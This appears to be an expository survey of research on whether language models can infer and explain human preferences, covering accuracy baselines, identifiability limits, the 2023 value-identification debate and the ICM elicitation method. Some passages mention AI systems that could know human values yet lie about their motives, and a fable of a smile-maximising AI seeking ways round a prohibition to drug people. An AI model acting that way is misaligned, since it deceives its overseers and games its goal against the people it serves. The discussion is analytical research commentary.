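# Evidence on whether language models can infer and explain human preferences

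## What the claim says and what would count as evidence

Preference inference is the task of working out what a person wants from what they say and do. Economists, pollsters and designers of recommendation software have long done it with surveys and records of choices. Recently, researchers have also used language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The model asks a person questions, infers their preferences and describes them in words for other software to act on. These methods assume that a model can do all three reliably.

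In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a system for the social network BlueSky in which a language model interviews users about the feed they would like. The questions come one at a time, first about the feed's purpose, then topics, then qualities such as tone, and the user marks how much each answer matters. From the conversation, the model writes a specification that the system uses to filter and rank real posts. In one example, the user had asked for unbiased news from reliable, well-sourced stories, and the interview produced a far longer specification. Short factual updates on US politics with a link to a reputable source scored highest, and rumours presented as fact scored zero. Posts lost marks for alarmist wording, partisan framing, and foreign news with no bearing on the United States.

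To write such a document well, a model has to know what people in general want. Almost nobody wants fabricated news, for example, so asking about it would waste the user's time. The model also has to infer what this particular user wants, since many readers like foreign news and some enjoy partisan rants. Finally, it has to explain why the user wants it. Suppose the user rejects a shrill post about a protest in Paris. If the user objected to foreign news, a calm report from Paris should be filtered out too, but if the user objected to the tone, the calm report should be kept. A summary that gives the wrong reason can fit every past choice and still sort new posts badly.

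A model can have one of these capacities without the others. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, separated general knowledge from individual inference using click records from Microsoft's news service. The task was to pick which of the stories on offer a reader had clicked. Random guessing was right 21.8% of the time, and picking the story with the best past click rate was right 26.1% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet reached 28.7% with no information about the reader and 38.1% with the reader's history. The model's general knowledge of readers therefore added about seven points over chance, and the individual's history added more than nine more. In a different test by the same researchers, Claude Opus 5.5 guessed which of two headlines for the same article drew more clicks and was right 72.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The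 records for that test don't identify individual readers, so the result is evidence only of how well the model predicts what people in general will click.

### The basic terms

A *preference* is a person's ranking of some options over others. For example, Ana, an imagined reader, prefers an article on school budgets to one on football transfers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) stresses that preferences are subjective and comparative, unlike a judgment that a single thing is good. Ana may prefer the school budgets article whether she likes both articles or neither. A preference also differs from a choice, since Ana may click on the football story only because it is at the top of the page. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, without reference to mental states, but economists have largely not followed him.

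A *value* is a general consideration, such as honesty or privacy, that a person treats as a reason across many choices. If Ana values privacy, that bears on both which phone she buys and which news sites she registers with.

A *reward function* is a rule that gives each option a number for how much a person wants it. Often the number is a weighted sum of the option's features:

R(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + w₃f₃(x)

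Suppose the three features are whether an article is local, whether it links to a source and whether it is alarmist, and Ana's weights are +2, +1 and −3. A local, sourced, alarmist article scores 2 + 1 − 3 = 0. A sourced article that is neither local nor alarmist scores 1, so she prefers it.

An *elicitation method* is a procedure for finding out what a person wants. Examples include asking Ana to choose between pairs of articles, the BlueSky interview, and the five-minute question sessions that a model conducted in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023). To check the result, researchers use *held-out choices*, which are real choices that they hide from the model and use only to test its predictions. If Ana has accepted or rejected fifty articles, researchers might show the model forty of her decisions and have it predict the other ten.

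### Why 70% accuracy can mean almost anything

Suppose a model correctly predicts 70% of Ana's held-out choices. Whether that is impressive depends on the population baseline and the retest ceiling. The *population baseline* is the accuracy of always guessing what people in general prefer, with no information about Ana. If 68% of her choices are the popular ones, the baseline is 68%. The *retest ceiling* is how often people repeat their own answers when asked again. If Ana gives the same verdict on nine out of ten articles two weeks later, her ceiling is 90%.

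In each hypothetical case below, the model's accuracy is 70%. The last column shows the model's gain over the baseline as a fraction of the largest possible gain, (accuracy − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline).

| Invented case | Population baseline | Retest ceiling | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers mostly agree, and stick to their answers | 68% | 90% | 9% |
| Readers split evenly, and often waver | 50% | 72% | 91% |
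| Readers are close to unanimous | 78% | 95% | below zero |

The same score is nearly worthless in the top row and close to the best possible in the middle row. In the bottom row, the interview did harm, since a program that ignored Ana's answers would have served her better.

In Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, whose latest version uses Claude Opus 5.5, an AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 US adults for about two hours. Opus then used the interviews to predict their answers to questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and got 69.4% right. Always naming the sample's most common answer gave 59.3%, and participants matched their own answers two weeks later 79.5% of the time. The interviews therefore closed half of the gap between those two figures. A demographic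 profile alone gave 60.4%, which closed about a twentieth of it. Random guessing would have given 35%, so even the demographic profile would look successful against that baseline.

Models can also score below the baseline. In *Rushes*, Xu, Leandro and colleagues (2026) recorded how Xbox players steered branching stories, usually by choosing one of four continuations. Given each player's history, OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) correctly predicted 34.2% of the choices, while always picking the most popular option gave 36.4%. A conventional recommender algorithm reached 37.7%, so the histories did contain some information about individual players' preferences, but not much.

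Comparing a model with one fitted to a different user is a stricter control than comparing it with the popular answer. Any reader's history gives a model information about the task, such as what kinds of articles are on offer, and the resulting improvement can be mistaken for insight into the individual. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) controls for this by scoring a user's held-out choices twice, once with a reward function fitted to that user and once with one fitted to a random other user. The difference between the two scores is the gain from personalisation.

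A good model can beat the ceiling set by a person's retest rate, which is how often they give the same answer when asked again. Suppose a person picks their usual option in a pair with probability p each time, independently. Two of their answers match when both are the usual option or both are the unusual one, so the retest rate is p² + (1 − p)². A model that always names the usual option is right with probability p. At p = 0.8, the person repeats their answer 68% of the time and the model is right 80% of the time.

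That retest rate is realistic. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that when people compared pairs of AI responses a second time, they chose the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9% when their first preference had been strong and 58.6% when it had been slight. If people favored one response 80% of the time in every comparison, a perfect model could predict 80% of their choices. If some preferences were firm and the rest were coin tosses, it could predict only 68%. The retest rate is therefore a practical target, but a model can slightly exceed it without cheating. Click records usually provide no estimate of the highest possible accuracy, because readers can't repeat their first look at a front page.

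The ceiling also depends heavily on which questions the test includes. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the cases over ten sessions in two weeks, changing only the order of presentation. In the larger of their two studies, people gave their own more frequent answer over 99% of the time in cases where nearly everyone agreed, but only 86–88% of the time in controversial ones. A test full of easy cases therefore has both a high ceiling and a high baseline. A model has room to show that it can infer an individual's preferences in the controversial cases, where people are also least consistent.

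Someone's answers may be unsteady because they have no settled preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that some of the human ratings companies use to train chatbots express no preference, only the rater's need to give an answer, and that others express a preference the rater formed on the spot from whatever came to mind. If Ana has no preference until someone asks, a model cannot be right or wrong about it beforehand, and an interview may itself determine what she comes to prefer. Steady answers can also mislead, because people may consistently use the same word to mean different things. In the paper's example, one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. "Unbiased" in a request for news is similarly ambiguous, and repeating the question would not reveal the ambiguity.

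### Predicting a choice and explaining it

Baselines and ceilings help assess how well a model predicts choices, but not whether it can say why people make them. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, argues that researchers often conflate three claims. *Decision prediction* is the claim that a model captures patterns in what people choose, and accuracy on held-out choices supports it directly. *Rationale generation* is the claim that a model produces coherent, plausible accounts of choices, and it is supported when readers or experts judge those accounts plausible, clear or informative. *Decision explanation* is the claim that an account tracks what actually produced the choice. Supporting it requires evidence that ties the account to a stated target, such as a person's sensitivity to losses, and that a model generating only plausible rationales could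 not also have supplied.

A system can succeed at the first two without achieving the third. It may be, in Wang's words, "a successful predictor followed by a persuasive narrator". Suppose the feed model correctly predicts that Ana will skip certain stories, and writes that she dislikes alarmism. That explanation is plausible but false, because she skips long articles and the alarmist ones happen to be long. Showing her a short alarmist article and a long calm one would reveal the mistake, but more data in which the alarmist articles are also long would not.

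In Wang's example, a model predicts which gambles people take and writes that they are averse to losses. But a general dislike of risk or attention to the most striking outcome could have produced the same choices. An experimenter could distinguish between these explanations by restating gains as losses and checking whether choices shift as the model's explanation implies. Wang sets four requirements in all for crediting an explanation.

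Ana's own agreement, which researchers call *endorsement*, does not settle the question either. It counts for something, because a description that its subject rejects is doubtful. But Wang cites experiments in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly switched. Written reasoning that accurately records the model's own calculation is also not enough, since the model may rely on a clue that Ana never noticed.

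A model can predict preferences accurately and still misjudge how much a particular feature matters. In the headline test, headlines with a question mark tended to lose to their rivals. Claude Opus 5.5 got most pairs right, but Jung and An found that its picks reflected less than half of that penalty, which is less than expected given its overall accuracy.

Wang's standard is arguably too high for a news feed, where a plausible reason that Ana can correct may be all she needs, provided she reads it. That objection fails when a method applies her supposed reasons to decisions she will never inspect, because she won't notice the harm a wrong reason does there.

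### Inferring, caring and wanting

A model can infer Ana's preferences well without serving them. A platform could use an accurate profile of Ana to show her the alarmist stories she asked to avoid, because she clicks on them. People arguing about AI risk have long drawn this distinction, with the slogan "the genie knows but doesn't care". The 2023 essay *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* argues that OpenAI's GPT-4 can tell good outcomes from bad almost as well as an average person, but explicitly does not claim that GPT-4 cares about bringing the good ones about. Accuracy on held-out choices is evidence only that a model can infer preferences, and other tests are needed to show how it uses that ability.

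Whether a model has preferences of its own is a separate question, and it matters for inference only if those preferences affect the model's guesses about people. When Jung and An asked a small open model, Qwen3-8B, which headline it would click as a reader, it favoured headlines with question marks, which real readers clicked less. It also favoured them when asked which headline had drawn more clicks. Either a preference for question marks or a mistake about readers would produce this pattern, and either would do the same damage to Ana's feed.

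Evidence on the three capacities comes from several kinds of work. Mathematical results set limits on what any observer could learn from choices. Tests of moral and everyday judgement provide evidence about what models know of people in general, while choice experiments and benchmarks on real and simulated people provide evidence about how well models infer individual preferences. Some researchers look for signs of the inferred preference inside the model. Others compare written reasons with what actually drove a choice, or test complete elicitation systems with their intended users.

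## What can be inferred from choices in principle

Any single choice is consistent with many different preferences. Observing more choices removes some of that ambiguity. The rest would remain even if an observer could predict everything a person will ever do, because different preferences, combined with different mistakes, can produce the same behaviour.

### One choice, several explanations

The standard way to learn preferences from choices is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which AI companies also use when they train chatbots on human ratings. It gives the probability that a person picks option a over option b:

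P(a over b) = σ(θ·(φ(a) − φ(b)))

Here φ(a) is a list of numbers describing the features of option a, and θ is the list of weights the person puts on those features. The dot product multiplies each difference between the options by its weight and adds up the results. The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns the total into a probability, so a total of 0 gives 50% and a total of 2 gives 88%. The model is therefore a weighted-sum reward function with random error.

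Suppose a traveller chooses a nonstop JetBlue flight for $400 over a one-stop American Airlines flight for $300. The features are whether the airline is JetBlue, the price in hundreds of dollars, and the number of stops, so subtracting the American flight's features from the JetBlue flight's gives (1, 1, −1). Four travellers with quite different preferences would have been equally likely to make this choice. The last column shows which flight each would choose if a one-stop JetBlue flight and a nonstop American flight both cost $300.

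| Invented traveller | Weights (JetBlue, price, stops) | Chance of the choice she made | Chance of choosing JetBlue next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal to JetBlue | (2, 0, 0) | 88% | 88% |
| Hates stops | (0, 0, −2) | 88% | 12% |
| Likes expensive flights | (0, 2, 0) | 88% | 50% |
| Likes JetBlue, dislikes cost and stops | (2, −1, −1) | 88% | 73% |

Her first choice gives no evidence about which of these travellers she is. The second choice would help, because it separates her preference about the airline from her preference about stops. With three features, a few well-chosen pairs would be enough to estimate the weights fairly well.

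Real options differ in far more than three ways. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) describe each option with 4,096 numbers computed from its text. Fifty choices can constrain at most fifty combinations of the weights on those numbers, which leaves thousands of others free. People rarely notice the problem because they immediately discard most explanations. In the paper's example, a student picks Brown University over Penn State. People assume that she liked the small classes, not that she preferred the name that comes earlier in the alphabet. The Bradley–Terry model has no basis for discarding the alphabetical explanation unless someone builds one in.

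A traveller's words can also help show what she prefers. If she asks for "the JetBlue flight" when she could have said "the expensive flight", the airline is probably what matters to her. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) built a model on this idea in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*. The model assumes that people choose their words both to get the right flight now and to tell the listener what to book in future. They tested it on a game in which one player had secret flight preferences and described flights to another. The model was 12% more accurate, in relative terms, than models that used the words only to identify a flight. The gain depends on the assumption about how people choose their words. If a traveller named the airline only because it was printed in large type, the model would wrongly infer that she cared about it.

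Even with perfect data of this kind, an observer cannot distinguish someone who cares mildly and chooses carefully from someone who cares a lot and chooses carelessly. Lin and colleagues' formula for choices multiplies the reward by a "rationality parameter", which is high for people who reliably pick their best option. Doubling this parameter and halving every weight in the reward leaves the predicted choices unchanged.

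### The same behaviour from opposite wants

The flight example assumed that the traveller picks what she wants, apart from random slips. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, which turns what the person wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. They also assume that the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so further observation would add nothing.

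Suppose that Ana always clicks on stories about school budgets and never on stories about football. She may want to read about budgets and be good at getting what she wants. She may instead want to read about football but always click on what she wants least. Or she may want nothing and follow a fixed rule that assigns a click to every page. In the first case, she has reward R and planner p, which turns rewards into choices. In the second, she has reward −R and planner −p, which treats any reward as p would treat its opposite, so the two minus signs cancel. In the third, her reward is zero and her planner ignores it. All three cases produce the same clicks. For any reward function, some planner would produce exactly Ana's clicks, so her clicks alone cannot rule out any reward function.

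An observer can't rule out the second and third accounts by preferring the simplest account that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the planner and the reward. Any account that reproduces Ana's behaviour must contain enough information to generate it, so no account can be much shorter than a bare description of that behaviour. The fixed-rule account is little more than such a description, so it is among the simplest available. The account in which she wants the opposite needs only two extra minus signs.

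A realistic account of Ana's choices is probably longer than the fixed rule, because it has to state how strongly each bias affects her. For example, people will pay more for something after seeing a large, irrelevant number, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The fixed rule needs no theory of mistakes, so a preference for simplicity would favour the view that Ana wants nothing.

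Parts of this argument are less certain than others. Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the realistic account had a one-letter name. Armstrong and Mindermann also support the claim that realistic accounts are longer only with informal arguments, so it remains a conjecture. But the problem with R and −R doesn't depend on that conjecture, because two minus signs add little to a program's length in any ordinary language.

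This kind of tie would be harmless in physics. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an essay by one of the two authors, points out that when two theories make identical predictions, no data will ever change their relative probability, and anyone can use either. The tie matters for preferences because people want to act on the answer. A news feed that modeled Ana as wanting −R would predict her clicks perfectly but try to hide the stories she likes.

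A less absurd case comes from poker. A player with a very strong hand calls her opponent's bet. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and judge from his confidence that he has the one hand that beats hers. The two explanations give her opposite preferences. Anyone who watched her in other games would probably find out which is true, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that such an observer already relies on many assumptions about how people behave.

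### Where the assumptions come from

People work out what others want, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and argue that observation alone cannot supply these assumptions. One such assumption, in the Bradley–Terry model, is that mistakes are random and become rarer as the gap in value between the options grows. If Ana clicks on the top story out of habit, that assumption is false, and the model will count her habit as a preference for whatever editors put at the top.

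*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this error with a hypothetical "smart pantry" that tracks what its owner eats and restocks the shelves. The owner can't resist Doritos, so he has been buying only small bags. The pantry detects that the bags are always empty and orders bigger ones. Its predictions of what he will eat are good, but the bigger bags make him worse off. The *inversion problem* is the problem of inferring from behaviour a mental state that the data don't record. The paper compares this to sonar. A submarine crew can turn echo times into distances because physics describes how sound travels through water. Without the physics, more echoes would not help.

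Inferring preferences from behaviour requires a theory of psychology in place of the physics. Kleinberg and colleagues discuss an audit of Facebook, which found that the main feed gave a lower rank to posts by friends of a different race, even after allowing for the user's interest in the content. Users said that they valued those friends' posts equally. They might have said so to look good, but Facebook's friend suggestions, which draw on more deliberate choices, did not show the same bias. In a laboratory version, time pressure seemed to increase the bias. This is decent evidence that quick clicks and considered choices differ. Click records cannot show that the considered choices are the real preference. Kleinberg and colleagues openly assume this by defining preferences as what people would choose if they deliberated more, which is a reasonable normative assumption.

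Once assumptions have ruled out some explanations of a person's choices, experiments can help narrow down the rest. Suppose one restaurant serves a good meal 80% of the time and another 40%, but a diner fails to register half of her good meals, so she experiences rates of 40% and 20%. A diner who registers every good meal, in a town where the true rates are 40% and 20%, would make the same choices with the same probabilities if she started with the same beliefs and chose in the same way. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. For a fixed bias of this sort, an observer who sees only choices can do no better than guess which diner is which, however long the observer watches.

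They also prove that intervention can expose a different fault, confirmation bias, in which people discount results that contradict their beliefs. The experimenter makes a diner's favourite restaurant fail many times in a row. A clear-sighted diner gives up on it, while a biased one who began with enough confidence keeps going back. The test cannot detect the diner who overlooks good meals, because she notices the bad ones and gives up too. An experimenter therefore has to suspect the right kind of error before designing the test. It remains an open question whether anyone could detect confirmation bias just by watching.

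### Human writing as a source of assumptions

Language models may have an advantage over older methods here, because they learn from text in which people explain their choices. People write that they finished the whole bag and wish they hadn't, or that they took the job for the money and regretted it. Wojtowicz and colleagues argue that models pick up assumptions about people's reasons from such text, since a model that has to explain a choice usually gives sensible reasons. Robotics researchers already use this ability. In *Masked IRL* (2025), a language model helps a robot decide which reward function a person intended when several fit the person's demonstrations.

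This is a good answer to the wilder possibilities. Writing is behaviour too, so a reader could in principle suppose that everyone means the opposite of what they write. But a model that treats "I wish I hadn't" as regret makes the ordinary assumption that people mean what they write, and it will give almost no weight to the possibility that Ana is trying to avoid what she likes.

Inference is harder when two ordinary explanations fit the same choices, as when the articles Ana skips are both long and alarmist. Suppose a model has learned from text to treat dislike of alarmism as nine times as likely as dislike of length. Ana's record fits both explanations equally well, so the model will report with 90% confidence that she dislikes alarmism, although her choices give it no evidence for that reason over the other. If nine in ten such readers do dislike alarmism, the model will be right about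 most of them and wrong about every reader who dislikes length. Choices between a short alarmist article and a long calm one can correct this error. If a reader who dislikes length is four times as likely to pick the short article as one who dislikes alarmism, picking it twice is enough to make length the more likely explanation. An elicitation method that never offers such a choice will keep attributing a dislike of alarmism to readers who dislike length.

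That calculation also assumed that the nine-to-one figure was right, but text is an uneven record of how people choose. Readers post reviews of novels they finished and say nothing about the headlines they scrolled past. Their explanations of themselves and others may be flattering or wrong. Models could therefore learn what people commonly believe about human behaviour instead of how people behave, and there is some evidence that they do. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) found that models' guesses were closer to how people expect others to act than to how people actually act.

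Research on health apps points the same way. In *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?*, Albers, de Groot and colleagues (2025) used four studies of apps for quitting smoking or improving mental well-being. They gave five models a short description of a user, such as how confident she was about quitting, and of what the app did next, then asked them to predict her response, such as how much effort she would put into an exercise. The models did about as well as human raters with the same information, and both fell short of data from real users. We would expect this result if models learn from text what people believe about each other. The evidence is weak, though, because a few facts about a stranger may not be enough for anyone to predict her response well, and the models were small or middling by late-2026 standards.

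Some text records what people actually did, including sales figures and a century of psychology experiments. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) acknowledges that models have become better at predicting human behaviour, but finds that when models make choices themselves, their sensitivity to price is more stable than people's. A method that substitutes a model's own choices for a shopper's would therefore make the shopper's price sensitivity look more stable than it is.

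Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. A model that has learned mostly from one culture's writing may absorb that culture's assumptions and explain people elsewhere in terms they would reject.

### Preferences that form when someone asks

Many psychologists think that people often work out a preference only when asked for it, whereas the discussion so far has assumed that the preference already exists. The classic evidence comes from gambling experiments that Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published in 1971. When offered bets such as an 80% chance of winning $5 and a 10% chance of winning $40, many people choose the safer bet but name a higher price for the riskier one. A common explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the dollars, while choosing draws attention to the chance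 of winning.

No reward function can rank the long shot both above and below the safer bet. If one model learned from such a person's choices and another from her prices, each could predict new answers of its own kind, but they would disagree about which bet she prefers. High accuracy on held-out choices would not reveal this conflict, because those choices were collected by asking the same kind of question as in the training data.

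Smaller influences also matter. Armstrong and Mindermann cite findings that the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and that the order of survey questions changed how people described their own values. In another experiment, some participants changed their answer to a puzzle about gambles after hearing an argument that one answer was the rational one. So an observer can't simply ask people which of their choices were mistakes, because that judgment shifts too.

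People can still have some preferences before anyone asks about them. In the kidney-allocation experiments by Boerstler and colleagues, people were almost perfectly consistent in the easy cases and wavered in the controversial ones. Similarly, Ana may firmly dislike fabricated news but have no settled view on how much foreign coverage she wants. An observer can discover her dislike of fabricated news. But her answer about foreign coverage may depend on whether an interviewer asks "Do you want to stay informed about the world?" or "Would you give up local stories for it?", and she held neither view before being asked.

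A "correct" inference can then mean several things, and a claim of accuracy is incomplete unless it is clear which one is meant. The most modest inference predicts what Ana will choose when asked in a particular way, which is all that an ordinary test on held-out choices measures. A more ambitious one would also predict how her answer changes with the question, which would be real knowledge of Ana even though it doesn't identify a single preference. For a tool that acts on her behalf, Kleinberg and colleagues' standard of what she would choose on reflection is more attractive. It works when different fair ways of reflecting lead her to the same choice. When they don't, the correct inference is that she has no settled preference, and a model that confidently reports one is wrong.

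## Tests of whether models know what people in general value

Before a model sees any of Ana's choices, it can guess what she wants only from what it knows about people in general. Those guesses also affect how it explains her choices later. In 2023, AI safety researchers argued at length about how much of this general knowledge models have and whether it matters. The argument was heated, but they disagreed less than it seemed about how much models know.

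### The argument over value identification

Matthew Barnett began the debate with *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, which criticises the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI. The essay discusses *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, an older parable by MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which someone's mother is in a burning building and the person wishes for her to be far from its centre. Throwing her out of a window would grant the wish, but the person also wanted her alive and unburned, and could have added many more conditions. Barnett calls the problem of capturing all such conditions *value identification*. A solution would be a function that people can run on any outcome to score it about as an ordinary person would.

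Barnett argued that GPT-4 came close to being such a function. He based this mostly on everyday experience of GPT-4 giving sensible answers to ethical questions and usually doing what users meant, even when their words allowed something worse. MIRI's Nate Soares had illustrated the danger of AI with the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*, which keeps filling a cauldron until the room floods. Barnett did not expect near-future models to make that kind of mistake.

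Yudkowsky replied that he had not thought at any time since 1996 that a superintelligence would struggle to predict what people would approve of. He expected the hard part to be making an AI want the right things, and said the complexity of human values matters because all of it has to get into what the AI wants. He compared better prediction to smoother ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine, which would help if the machine could work at all. Soares recalled predicting, around the start of 2022, that ethical questions would be no harder for models than other questions.

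Barnett replied that he had not accused MIRI of expecting machines to be ignorant of human values. He was arguing that programmers can build on GPT-4's verdicts because it gives them to anyone who asks, whereas a model could know what people value and still lie about it or say nothing. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, asked what this adds, since a programmer could always have asked a person. Another participant answered objections of this kind by saying that a person on the phone lacks the context and is too slow to consult about every decision. That answer is convincing for something like a news feed, where no person could judge every post on Ana's behalf.

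In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett allowed that GPT-4 might only be predicting human morality, or even lying about its motives, rather than caring about the values it describes. He found it more plausible that its training had generalised well, but added that this would not guarantee the same for AIs smarter than humans.

MIRI's other objection was that a good judge of ordinary outcomes may fail when a powerful system searches for whatever scores highest. Bensinger quotes Yudkowsky's fable about an AI that aims to produce smiles. At first, it can only do so by making people happy. When it gets smarter, it proposes injecting them with heroin. The programmers forbid that, so it looks for a way to make people's brains produce opiates instead. More complicated goals can fail in the same way, but the flaw is harder to see in advance. Barnett partly agreed. He said a human-level description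 of our values might have strange bugs when a system pushed it to extremes, and that people would need other methods to catch them, but he still counted the description as progress. Researchers would need a separate test to find out whether a judge stays accurate under that pressure.

One reader of the exchange pointed out that the two sides also meant different things by "human values". Barnett meant roughly what people say when asked what they value or what they would do. Yudkowsky and Soares often meant what humanity would want if it knew more and reflected far better than anyone has yet, which Yudkowsky calls *coherent extrapolated volition*. GPT-4 or a random passer-by can report values in the first sense. Working out values in the second sense might require moral ideas that nobody has had, and the reader doubted that this sense was even coherent.

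In the first sense, both sides thought models could learn what people value. That is the sense that matters for predicting Ana's choices, and researchers can test it by comparing a model's judgements with ordinary people's.

### Early tests and their problems

The first large tests gave models short descriptions of behaviour and asked them to predict how people had labelled each one. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released the best known of these tests, ETHICS, in 2020. It covers justice, duties, utilitarian reasoning, virtue and commonsense morality, and the models of the time did badly on it. A correct label shows little about whether a model understands the reason for it, so some researchers also asked for explanations.

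In *ValueDCG*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023) called these two abilities "know what" and "know why". The findings changed between versions of the paper, and those below come from the latest, dated June 2024. The test covered thirteen values, three from ETHICS and ten, such as security, tradition and power, from a second dataset, ValueNet. For "know what", the model had to say whether a text expressed a given value. For "know why", the researchers gave it the correct label and asked it to explain the label, rewrite the text to express the opposite value, and rebut another reading of the text. GPT-4o then graded each answer from 1 to 5.

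| Model | Know what | Know why | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 45.3 | 67.2 | 23.4 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 45.0 | 69.8 | 24.9 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 51.5 | 71.8 | 26.0 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 48.3 | 66.9 | 19.5 |

The paper treats a wider gap as a sign of poorer understanding, so it concludes that larger Llama 2 models understand human values less well. The evidence for that is weak. The largest model scored higher than the smallest on both averages, and its gap was narrower on seven of the thirteen values. The average gap widened almost entirely because of security, where it grew from 22.5 to 55.7. Without security, the average gap would be about 23.5 for both models. Zhang and colleagues also warn against comparing the two scores within a single model, because they come from different methods, but the gap is based on that comparison. A model that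 did badly at both tasks could also have a narrow gap.

Some of the low scores probably reflect faults in the test. On security, the largest model gave the expected label only 14.3% of the time, while random guessing among the three possible answers would have been right a third of the time. A lack of knowledge about security would not explain a score so far below chance. The model may have interpreted the questions differently from the people who labelled them, or the format may have caused errors.

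The "know why" scores are even harder to interpret. In one text from the materials, someone tells their mother that she can't be high on weed while caring for a young child. The dataset labels this as an expression of power, meaning control over people or resources. The model's explanation, which is about responsible parenting and the child's safety, is a sensible account of why someone might say this, but it does not explain the label, because it leaves out power. This fits Zhang and colleagues' suspicion that models can make up plausible reasons without understanding the value. The grader was another language model, which the researchers had adjusted to agree with ten educated annotators aged 20 to 30, but it still tended to give higher marks than they did.

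Asking people to judge a model's advice avoids the problem of disputed labels. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of *The Ethicist*, a *New York Times* advice column. Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. This is good evidence that GPT-4o could give advice that people in general approve of. It is weaker evidence that the advice was right, since raters may reward a warm tone or a careful-sounding argument, and it is no evidence that the advice suited the person who wrote in.

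All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. Jung and An's headline test, which Claude Opus 5.5 got 72% right, is more recent, but it measures knowledge of what people click on rather than their moral views.

### Finding the judgements already in a model

Another weakness of any test that uses human labels is that those labels may be less accurate than the model's own. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) describes a method designed to work without them, called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). It starts with a *pretrained* model, which has learned to predict text but has not been trained further to act as an assistant. The researchers give the model unlabelled claims, such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B", and the method searches for a set of true-or-false labels that fit together.

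It measures how well they fit in two ways. The first is *mutual predictability*. The method hides one label, shows the model all the other claims with their labels, and records the probability that the model gives to the hidden label. It repeats this for every claim and adds up the logarithms:

M(D) = Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims)

Here D is the whole set of labelled claims, xᵢ is one claim and yᵢ is its label. M(D) is high when the labels follow a single idea that the model recognises, because each label is then easy to guess from the others. The second measure, I(D), counts contradictions, such as labelling both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true. The overall score is

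U(D) = α·M(D) − I(D)

where α sets how much predictability counts against contradictions.

The paper gives an example with four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of each. The probabilities in this table are invented to show how the scoring works.

| Claims labelled true | Probability of each label, given the others | M(D) | Contradictory pairs |
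|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty and correct code are more harmless | 0.90 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Lying and cheating are more harmless | 0.60 | −2.0 | 0 |
| Honesty and cheating are more harmless | 0.30 | −4.8 | 0 |
| All four | 0.95 | −0.2 | 2 |

The sensible labelling scores higher than the two other consistent ones. The labelling in the second row also follows a clear rule, but a model trained on human writing assigns a lower probability to "harmless" meaning the opposite of what people usually mean by it. Calling everything true is the most predictable labelling, since the model only has to repeat "true". The penalty for contradictions is meant to prevent this, but it is sometimes too small. With α = 50, the researchers' starting value, the last row would still score highest. They found that maximising the score alone left many contradictions, so their method also repairs them directly.

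Trying every possible labelling would take far too long, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. It gives random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. It picks another claim, favouring unlabelled ones that are logically related to those it has already labelled.
3. It gives that claim the label that the model finds most likely, given the rest.
4. It looks for contradictions and changes labels to remove them, choosing the consistent combination with the highest score.
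5. It keeps the result if the overall score has gone up. If the score has gone down, it sometimes keeps the result anyway, but less and less often as the search goes on.

The last step stops the search from settling too early on a poor set of labels. ICM can also return to a claim and relabel it. In one experiment, the researchers made all the starting labels wrong, and accuracy fell only moderately. Finally, the researchers train the model on the labels it produced.

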